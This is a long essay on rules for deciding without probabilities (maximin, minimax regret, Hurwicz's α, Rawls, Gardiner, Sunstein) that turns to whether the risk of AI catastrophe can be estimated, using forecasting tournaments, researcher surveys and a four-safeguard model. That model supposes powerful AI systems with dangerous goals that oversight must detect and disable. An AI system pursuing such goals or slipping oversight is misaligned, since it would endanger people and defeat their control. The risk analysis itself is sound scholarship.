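Savage devised minimax regret as a less pessimistic alternative to Wald's rule. The decision-maker's regret is the difference between the score she gets and the best score she could have had in that column. She chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again safeguards.

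| Option | Regret if it goes well | Regret if middling | Regret if catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Allow with safeguards | 30 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Ban | 110 | 50 | 0 | 110 |

If she assigns equal probabilities, her answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she realizes that the catastrophe could result from either an accident or sabotage, and gives each its own column with the same scores as before. Each of the four columns now has a probability of one quarter, and the averages become −465 for allowing, −25 for safeguards and −10 for the ban. She therefore bans the technology, although she has only split one column into two. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, since having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely.

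Adding an option that nobody wants can change which option is best under minimax regret. Suppose the official could also ban the technology and pay for a rival one, which would be useful only if the first were dangerous. This option scores −60 if the first technology would have gone well or had middling results, and 30 if it would have caused a catastrophe. Its largest regret is 160, so she rejects it. But it raises the best possible score in a catastrophe, which increases the largest regret from safeguards to 130. The ban's largest regret is still 110, so she now prefers the ban to safeguards. Savage accepted this kind of result. He wrote that a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available.

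Maximin has a similar weakness. Suppose a foreign government promises aid worth 100 if the technology turns out to be the catastrophic kind, whatever the official decides. The scores in the last column become −900, 0 and 90, and the worst results are now −900 for allowing, 0 for safeguards and −10 for the ban. She switches from the ban to safeguards, even though the promise adds the same amount to every option. A defender of maximin can reply that the aid makes the worst case less terrible, so the official has less reason to fear it.

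In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor listed reasonable-looking conditions for choosing without probabilities and found that each familiar rule violates at least one. An official choosing a rule must therefore decide which conditions she is most willing to give up.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and maximax in 1951. The chooser picks a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

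α × worst result + (1 − α) × best result

An α of 1 gives maximin and an α of 0 gives maximax. In the official's table, allowing scores 100 − 1,100α, safeguards score 70 − 170α, and the ban scores −10. Allowing beats safeguards only if α is below about 0.03, and the ban beats safeguards only if α is above about 0.47, so anyone whose α is between these figures chooses safeguards. The formula ignores the middling column, so the official would make the same choice even if safeguards scored −99 there.

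In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012) uses this idea in what he calls the α-precautionary principle. An official identifies the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decides how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand these steps, whereas the value judgments in technical models are often hidden. He also suggests that a central office could set a standard α, so that one agency would not be much more pessimistic than another.

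Farber applies the principle to climate change. He takes the end of civilization as the worst case and puts the loss at $1,000 trillion. For the best case, he supposes that warming brings a net benefit of $1 trillion. Even an optimist with an α of 0.01, who gives the best case 99 times as much weight as the worst, would then put the cost of doing nothing at

0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion ≈ $9 trillion

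Farber took the size of the loss, about 10¹⁶ dollars, from Nordhaus. That is $10,000 trillion, so the answer should be nearer $99 trillion. Either way, he concludes that governments should invest heavily in cutting emissions. But these sums are the value of removing the danger completely, and the calculation leaves out how much of the danger a given policy would remove.

Farber is less cautious about nanotechnology because its possible benefits, including cancer treatments and clean water, are also very large. He recommends more safety research and limits on uses that expose the public, but he would not try to stop development. He gives no figures for nanotechnology. If the worst case were again a loss of $1,000 trillion, an official with an α of 0.01 could let development continue only if the best case were worth more than about $10 trillion.

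### Whether α is a probability in disguise

In the official's table, an α of 0.2 gives the same scores as a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of success. A critic may therefore say that she has estimated a probability and called it α.

Giving the worst case a fixed weight, α, differs from assigning it a probability when options go wrong in different circumstances. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that earns 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or another crop that does the reverse. If he gives each crop's worst outcome a weight of 0.8, he values each crop at 20, so he would rather rent out his land for a certain 30. No probability of rain could justify this, because one of the two crops must have an expected value of at least 50. His α measures his pessimism rather than a probability, since he applies it to drought when he considers the first crop and to rain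 when he considers the second, and these can't both have a probability of 0.8.

In practice, people easily mix the weight they give the worst case, α, with a judgment of how likely it is. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who wrote that this weight might reflect concern about the size of the threat, pessimism and "possibly any hunch about which probability might be more or less plausible". An official who raises α because a catastrophe has come to seem likelier is estimating a probability, and she should say so to let others question the estimate.

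If she keeps α fixed, as a government-wide standard would encourage, a worst case with a 1 in 10 chance gets the same weight as one with a 1 in 10 million chance, so long as both are plausible enough to consider. Her decision then depends almost entirely on which scenarios she includes, and Farber gives no test for choosing them.

### When only a range of probabilities is known

An official facing bounded uncertainty has information that these rules don't use. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule for this situation, which in effect applies maximin to expected values instead of outcomes. The official finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities that the evidence allows, then chooses the option for which this value is highest.

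To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the technology either goes well or causes a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 20 percent.

| Option | Expected value at 0.1 percent | Expected value at 20 percent | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 98.9 | −120 | −120 |
| Allow with safeguards | 69.8 | 36 | 36 |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under the Gilboa and Schmeidler rule she chooses safeguards, whereas under plain maximin she would ban the technology. The two rules would agree if she could not exclude any probability from 0 to 100 percent, because each option's lowest expected value would then be its worst outcome. In this sense, plain maximin is the Gilboa and Schmeidler rule for someone who knows nothing about the odds.

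Only the pessimistic end of the range matters in this example. The official would make the same choice if the range were 19 to 20 percent, and she would switch to the ban if its upper end rose above 47 percent. A single alarmed expert could therefore determine the policy if she included his estimate in the range.

A less pessimistic version of the worst-case rule, which Farber also describes, gives some weight to the best case. Suppose one model of a policy's effects predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which to trust. An official who cares only about expected harm and gives the higher prediction a weight (α) of 0.7 would act as if the harm were $7.3 billion.

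Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms like Savage's, but weakened one that implies the sure-thing principle. Someone who follows the rule can therefore make the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. She can also make the mistake Weisbach described, of refusing two bets on a coin that would together guarantee a profit. She avoids this mistake if she judges the bets together, but governments usually decide on policies one at a time.

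### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous outside economics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented. He argued that they would choose principles that made the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs.

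Rawls did not recommend maximin for decisions in general. Sunstein quotes him calling it "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances, which have three features:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities, or has very little confidence in them.
- She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she would reject have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

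Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree. In the official's table, they are not all present to that degree. She has no probabilities, and a score of −1,000 may well be unacceptable, but the ban guarantees only −10, while safeguards might score 70. Unless she hardly cares about that difference, Rawls's three features do not support the ban.

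Suppose instead that allowing the technology would score 2 at best and −1,000 at worst, that no safeguards are available, and that a ban would score 0. Rawls's conditions now fit well. But an expected-value analyst would also ban the technology unless she thought the chance of catastrophe was below about 0.2 percent. The breakeven probability is low because there is little to gain and much to lose, so she hardly needs an estimate. This is a good reason to accept Rawls's conditions, and it explains why maximin looks less reasonable as the possible gains grow.

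### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Gardiner applies Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He begins with a person choosing between two options. If she takes the first, she will either receive $100 or be shot. If she takes the second, she will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Gardiner thinks she should take the second if she knows nothing about the probabilities. He concludes that people should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold.

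An expected-value analyst would usually agree with him here too. If the person values her life at $10 million, giving up $50 to avoid being shot is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 200,000. The two approaches differ only when the chance is lower. Sunstein points out that if it were known to be 1 in 10 million, the first option might well be better.

Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic. Without this condition, someone could use his principle against anything that has small benefits and an imaginable disaster. Sunstein finds the condition puzzling, because a person who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic already knows something about its probability. He suggests that Gardiner must mean cases in which people know that some chances are trivial but cannot put figures on the rest. This reading is coherent, but it makes Rawls's first condition less strict than it sounds,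 because the chooser has to be able to tell a trivial chance from a serious one.

Gardiner thought that climate change fitted the principle. The climate is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the costs of climate change, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disputes the last point. He says it is implausible that governments could care "very little, if anything" about what they would lose by following maximin, since much higher energy prices would probably cause unemployment and poverty.

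Gardiner says those losses are manageable, especially compared with what climate change might do, so he does not need to call them small in themselves. But an official who accepts a loss because the danger is so much larger is weighing costs against benefits, and she will then want to know how much each extra precaution achieves.

He also thought there was a reasonable case for applying the principle to genetically modified crops. Elster had argued in 1983 for applying maximin to nuclear power. He held that if two options have equally good best outcomes and nobody knows the odds, people should act as if the worst were bound to happen. Sunstein accepts this reasoning but says that both examples now look badly out of date. Elster had dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options" because the doubts about them were too great, and Sunstein asks what probabilities Elster was implicitly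 assuming.

### Sunstein on irreversible and catastrophic harm

After years of criticizing strong versions of precaution, Sunstein tried to describe a sensible one. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed separate principles for irreversible harms and for extremely large ones.

The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle treats taking a precaution as buying an option, which is a chance to decide later with better information. Suppose a city could fill in a wetland to build a port worth $100 million. The wetland is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and a year's study would show which. If the city builds now, it gains $100 million and loses a wetland worth $90 million on average, for an expected gain of $10 million. If it waits for the study, it will build only if the wetland is worth $20 million, so it has an even chance of gaining $80 million,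 for an expected gain of $40 million. Leaving the decision open is therefore worth up to $30 million.

An official without probabilities can't calculate that figure, but she can ask whether the study might change her mind and whether its results would come in time. If either answer is no, waiting has no option value. Precautions can also be irreversible. A city can't recover the money it spent on a sea wall if the sea rises less than expected. Since every death is irreversible, an official who applied the principle to all irreversible losses would face the paralysis objection again.

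The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is really a family of principles, which Sunstein set out, as Farber notes, in increasing order of stringency:

- Officials should take account of the full expected value of a catastrophe, even a very unlikely one, because people and politicians tend to neglect such risks.
- They should count the further damage that follows from the scale of a disaster, such as the collapse of hospitals and government.
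- They should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance.
- When they cannot assign probabilities, they should consider following maximin in some circumstances.

The version based on insurance can support quite costly precautions. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion, but a government might reasonably pay $2 billion to remove the danger. To justify that payment, the government still needs to know that the chance is roughly 1 in 1,000. Only the last version is meant for an official who has no such estimate.

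In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein wrote that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He found it attractive under four conditions: the worst case is very bad and fairly probable; the worst case is improbable but so terrible that its expected value is still large; officials face Knightian uncertainty; or the probability distribution has a fat tail. Under every condition except Knightian uncertainty, an official with good enough estimates could defend the precaution by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so maximin adds at most simplicity.

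In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, he published the book *Averting Catastrophe*, in which he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. In his 2024 paper on Knightian uncertainty, he considers the main objections to that view.

### The objection that the rule is trivial

If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for almost nothing, it obviously should. Sunstein gives the example of paying $1 to avoid a potentially catastrophic risk, a choice that needs no theory to justify it. The more fully a case satisfies Rawls's conditions, the less people will disagree about what to do.

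People disagree about the cases where avoiding the worst outcome would require large sacrifices. To rule out the worst case in every possible pandemic, governments might have to order people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". Sunstein says the real issue is whether officials should follow maximin even when they must give up something they care about. Anyone defending maximin in those cases would have to drop Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for further gains, and much of the rule's appeal comes from that condition.

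The Rawls and Gardiner principle can still be useful despite this objection, because officials sometimes refuse even a cheap precaution when nobody has quantified the danger. Farber reports that the American nuclear regulator would not discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear sites in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. The principle could have changed that practice, even if it seems trivial to a philosopher.

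### Harsanyi and infinite risk aversion

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known attack on Rawls's use of maximin in 1975. He imagined someone in New York who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, she has to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, so if she follows maximin and ignores the chance of dying in New York, she must take the bad job. Someone who chose this way would refuse any gain, however large, that slightly raised the chance of the worst outcome. In Weitzman's model, her risk aversion, η, would be infinite.

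Harsanyi thought that people who did not know their place in society should assume they were equally likely to be anyone and choose the society with the highest average utility. The equal-probability rule is less arbitrary here than in the official's table, because a society has a definite number of people, while nobody can say how many ways a technology could go wrong.

Sunstein replies that the charge of infinite risk aversion is wrong under Knightian uncertainty. The traveler knows plane crashes are rare. If she had no idea whether the chance was one in a million or one in two, staying home would not be strange. He concedes that the objection can succeed when the probability has known bounds. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, they would take maximin too far by giving up everything else to avoid it.

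This is a fair answer to Harsanyi's example, but it defends maximin only when uncertainty is nearly complete. In the official's original table, even on the assumption least favorable to safeguards, that the technology has middling results whenever it does not cause a catastrophe, the ban has a higher expected value than safeguards only if the chance of catastrophe is above 31 percent. If the official is confident that the chance is lower than that, she has some information about the probability and should use it. If she cannot say whether the chance is 1 percent or 90 percent, Harsanyi has not shown that the ban is unreasonable. Sunstein himself thinks regulators are rarely that ignorant.

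### Lost miracles

Maximin ignores the size of possible gains. If the best score for allowing the technology were 1 million instead of 100, an official following maximin would still ban it. Sunstein worries that regulators who follow maximin will lose what he calls miracles, extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. He cites the legal scholar Arden Rowell, who calls such benefits "wonders" in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020) and treats them as the counterpart of catastrophes, since they make people richer and healthier instead of poorer and sicker.

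A society that delays a miraculous technology can usually have it later, but it cannot try again after destroying itself. This difference makes miracles an imperfect mirror image of worst cases, though Sunstein says they may be one, and it underlies his principle for irreversible harm. It favors caution when officials expect to learn more, but it gives much less support to a permanent ban. It also does not apply to people who will die of a disease while they wait for the cure.

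An official could also hold, as Jonas did, that no gain, however large, makes up for an unacceptable loss. She would need to hold this view about losses in general, because otherwise she has no reason to give a miracle of unknown probability less weight than a catastrophe of unknown probability.

### Many hazards at once

Sunstein also imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It faces as many other hazards with known probabilities, from 1 to 90 percent, whose outcomes range from bad to extremely bad. It could remove any of these hazards, but only at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it must spend its money on the possible catastrophes, and after removing even one it may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event with a 90 percent chance. Sunstein thinks such a society could make itself miserably poor.

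Maximin has a worse problem in this example. Suppose that ten hazards could each destroy the world and the society can afford to remove nine. The worst outcome is the destruction of the world whether it removes nine hazards or none, so under plain maximin all its budgets are equally good. Removing nine is clearly better, but the obvious reason is that it makes destruction less likely, which is a judgment about probability even if it has no number.

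In experiments, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose a principle for distributing income. Most rejected both Harsanyi's principle of the highest average and Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. They preferred to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat precautions similarly.

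With a minimum score of −150, the official would rule out allowing the technology without restrictions and then compare safeguards with the ban on their other merits. With a minimum of −50, she would have to ban it. The minimum works like Steel's thresholds, and a critic will again ask how she chose it. She can base it on how large a loss society could recover from, which is often easier to judge than how likely the loss is.

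### Sunstein's qualified view

Sunstein concludes that officials can do a rough kind of cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. He compares an option that might bring 10 or −5 with another that might bring 15 or −6. An official who follows maximin takes the first, because its worst outcome is better. Sunstein says she should first ask how much the differences matter. If 15 is much better than 10 and she hardly cares about the difference between −5 and −6, she has little reason to take the first option. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

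In the life-and-death case, the numbers cannot be scores of how good each outcome is, because a step from −5 to −6 would then be a fifth as important as a step from 10 to 15. They must be something like money, and the official has to convert them into such scores before she can use them. If the numbers were already scores and the two options did well or badly together, the first option would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the bad outcome were above 83 percent. She could then reject that option without estimating the chance, but she would have to believe it was below that threshold.

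Sunstein has a similar example in which allowing a technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Under maximin, officials would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. Sunstein would allow it if that loss is not serious. He even recommends maximax in cases like this, where the options have similar worst outcomes and one has a far better best outcome.

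He ultimately concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. By this standard, the official in the first table has good reason to prefer safeguards to allowing the technology freely, since she gives up at most 30 and reduces the worst loss from 1,000 to 100. The case for moving from safeguards to a ban is much weaker, because she would give up as much as 80 more to reduce the worst loss by another 90.

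Sunstein thinks that in the hardest cases no simple rule is defensible and officials have to use their judgment. He does not claim to have proved that maximin is either irrational or required. He still says that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to excess ("if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it") and says the measures will help people sleep better.

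That remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier work on arsenic and drug approval, where he insisted that precautions can also kill people. The remark is reasonable if the extra precautions cost money that a society can spare. If they cause many deaths, officials would be following maximin where his own conditions rule it out.

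## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Sunstein's advice about catastrophes of unknown probability applies to advanced AI only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, and many people offer estimates of it, which they call p(doom). Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate was only 15 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They would call someone an optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousand times lower, and they think nobody has an estimate good enough to base policy on.

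### What an estimate must specify

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can do that much. The collapse of democratic norms also counted, even if nobody died.

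The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, defines an AI catastrophe much more narrowly, as one in which AI causes more than 10 percent of the people alive to die within five years. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, and it covers the next few thousand years.

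The deadline and the assumptions matter as much as the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel answered the same question for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Survey | What counts | By | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
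| MIT | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or social harm on a similar scale | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |

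A forecaster must also decide whether to count the precautions that people will take. If astronomers were certain to find and deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be practically zero. But a government that stopped the search because of this figure would raise the risk again. With asteroids, an analyst can at least calculate the risk if nobody took precautions. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway to sell them.

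Experts on the 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a large one could happen. Their low estimates of catastrophe are therefore partly predictions that governments will act, so an official can't cite them as a reason not to act. As Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote, she needs the probability of doom given each policy she might choose.

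Even professionals can misunderstand what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result in *Introducing LEAP* because the question had asked panelists what share of the panel would agree with a statement, rather than how probable the statement was.

### Past frequencies and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to justify the number to the public.
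2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, by a theory, or by a record of good judgment.
3. No past events are similar enough to human extinction from AI.
4. No theory of how AI will develop, or of whether people will keep control of it, is reliable enough.
5. Forecasters' judgments differ by orders of magnitude, and no record shows whose judgment to trust.
6. So no existing estimate can justify restricting AI development.

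On the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with car insurance, where choosing a different set of past accidents might change an estimate by about 20 percent. Forecasters have looked for precedents for AI in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the availability of comparable cases is a matter of degree, as Knight did when he wrote that a class of cases can always be found if the likeness between them is allowed to be loose enough.

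The premise that the probability cannot be estimated is convincing for the catastrophe as a whole, but weaker for some of the steps that might lead to it. Researchers could count how often governments have managed to restrict a profitable technology, or how often developers have found a serious security flaw only after release. These counts would not give a probability of extinction, but they could give people who are certain that a ban would hold, or that a safeguard has no flaws, reason to doubt it.

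For the fourth premise, asteroids are an example of a risk that a good theory helps to estimate. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a machine needs about as many computations as a human brain to match human intelligence. Even if this is right, it only helps to predict when such a machine might arrive, not whether it would harm anyone.

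The first premise is open to the different objection that permission also needs a justification, because someone who lives next to a dangerous factory can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a good rule for activities that endanger only the people who choose them, but the dispute is partly about whether AI is one of those activities. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but by their own argument nobody has the evidence to support such a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event.

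### The 2022 tournament

The fifth premise depends on evidence about forecasters. Much of it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers.

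Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants who best predicted what the others would say. It calls this reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
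| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the chance at 12 percent or more and another quarter at 0.25 percent or less.

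Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this makes more sense if participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they weighed the evidence impartially. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

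The design may also have contributed. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complain about slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Another quotes the full report's finding that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore not a random sample of people who know about AI.

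The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

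### Being right about progress and being right about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

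The forecasting results give little reason to trust the experts more than the superforecasters about extinction. The experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen, and over all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found practically no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

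The forecasters' answers also show that how fast AI progresses and whether it causes a catastrophe are separate questions. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. So if the superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of progress, correcting that mistake would raise their estimate to about 1 percent. The experts' estimate would still be six times higher, and a mathematics contest cannot test the reasons for that difference.

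Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, do not settle the matter either. Participants with better scores tended to give lower risks. Among experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for experts overall, but that top group had only five people. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew their friends' opinions.

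### Whether a track record could ever help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is exaggerating a rare danger. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

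These numbers are so large mainly because most of the questions are not about rare events. A referee who asked only about rare events could test a forecaster with far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events, and the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If her forecasts were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 questions are enough to cast serious doubt on her forecasts. For a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000, the referee would need about 30,000 questions, which is hard but not absurd.

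However, someone who exaggerates the danger of volcanoes and plane crashes may not exaggerate the danger of AI. The fifth premise still holds because nothing else is similar enough to extinction by AI, which restates the third premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1 percent and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. That is far above the lower figure, but it is also the right number for calculating an expected value, for the same reason that Ord and colleagues include the chance that a safety argument is mistaken in a risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that people who already fear AI are more likely to study the danger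 or take up forecasting.

### The 2026 panel and surveys of researchers

The institute's panel considered the subject again in May and June 2026. For slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. For rapid progress, the estimates were 1 percent, 5 percent and 10 percent. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

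If these are the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance should put the risk by 2100 at 4 percent, and someone who gives it a 75 percent chance should put it at 8 percent. Even a large disagreement about progress only doubles the estimate. People disagree much more about what powerful AI would do.

The superforecasters on the panel gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, somewhat higher than the experts' 62 percent. Together with the 2022 results, this suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about whether such a disaster could grow large enough to threaten humanity. Smaller disasters will provide some evidence on that, but it may come too late to help prevent a larger one.

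Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but give each of them less time to think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave all occupations an even chance of being fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions.

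Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are. It still shows that the fear extends beyond a few eccentrics. But combining thousands of answers makes them more accurate only if their errors partly cancel, as they did for the tournament's near-term questions, and an error that most respondents share does not cancel.

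### Four safeguards

Instead of asking for one number, Cappelen and colleagues divide the question into parts. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would lead to such systems.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
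- Oversight: some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Calling the failures T, C, A and O, the probability of this is

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C|T) × P(A|T and C) × P(O|T, C and A)

If each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. At 90 percent it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, and at 10 percent it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The pessimist's figure is more than 6,000 times the optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine about each safeguard. Someone who gives each safeguard between a 5 and a 25 percent chance should put doom between 32 and 81 percent. (Cappelen and colleagues give the lower end as 24 percent, which seems to be a slip.)

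"AI Survival Stories" argues that strong optimists, who put the chance of doom below 5 percent, are overconfident. Companies are pouring money and talent into more powerful systems, and a ban would have to hold worldwide even though every country would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. Even someone who sees an 80 percent chance that technical barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful must believe that, if it does, alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working. Otherwise the chance of doom is not below 5 percent.

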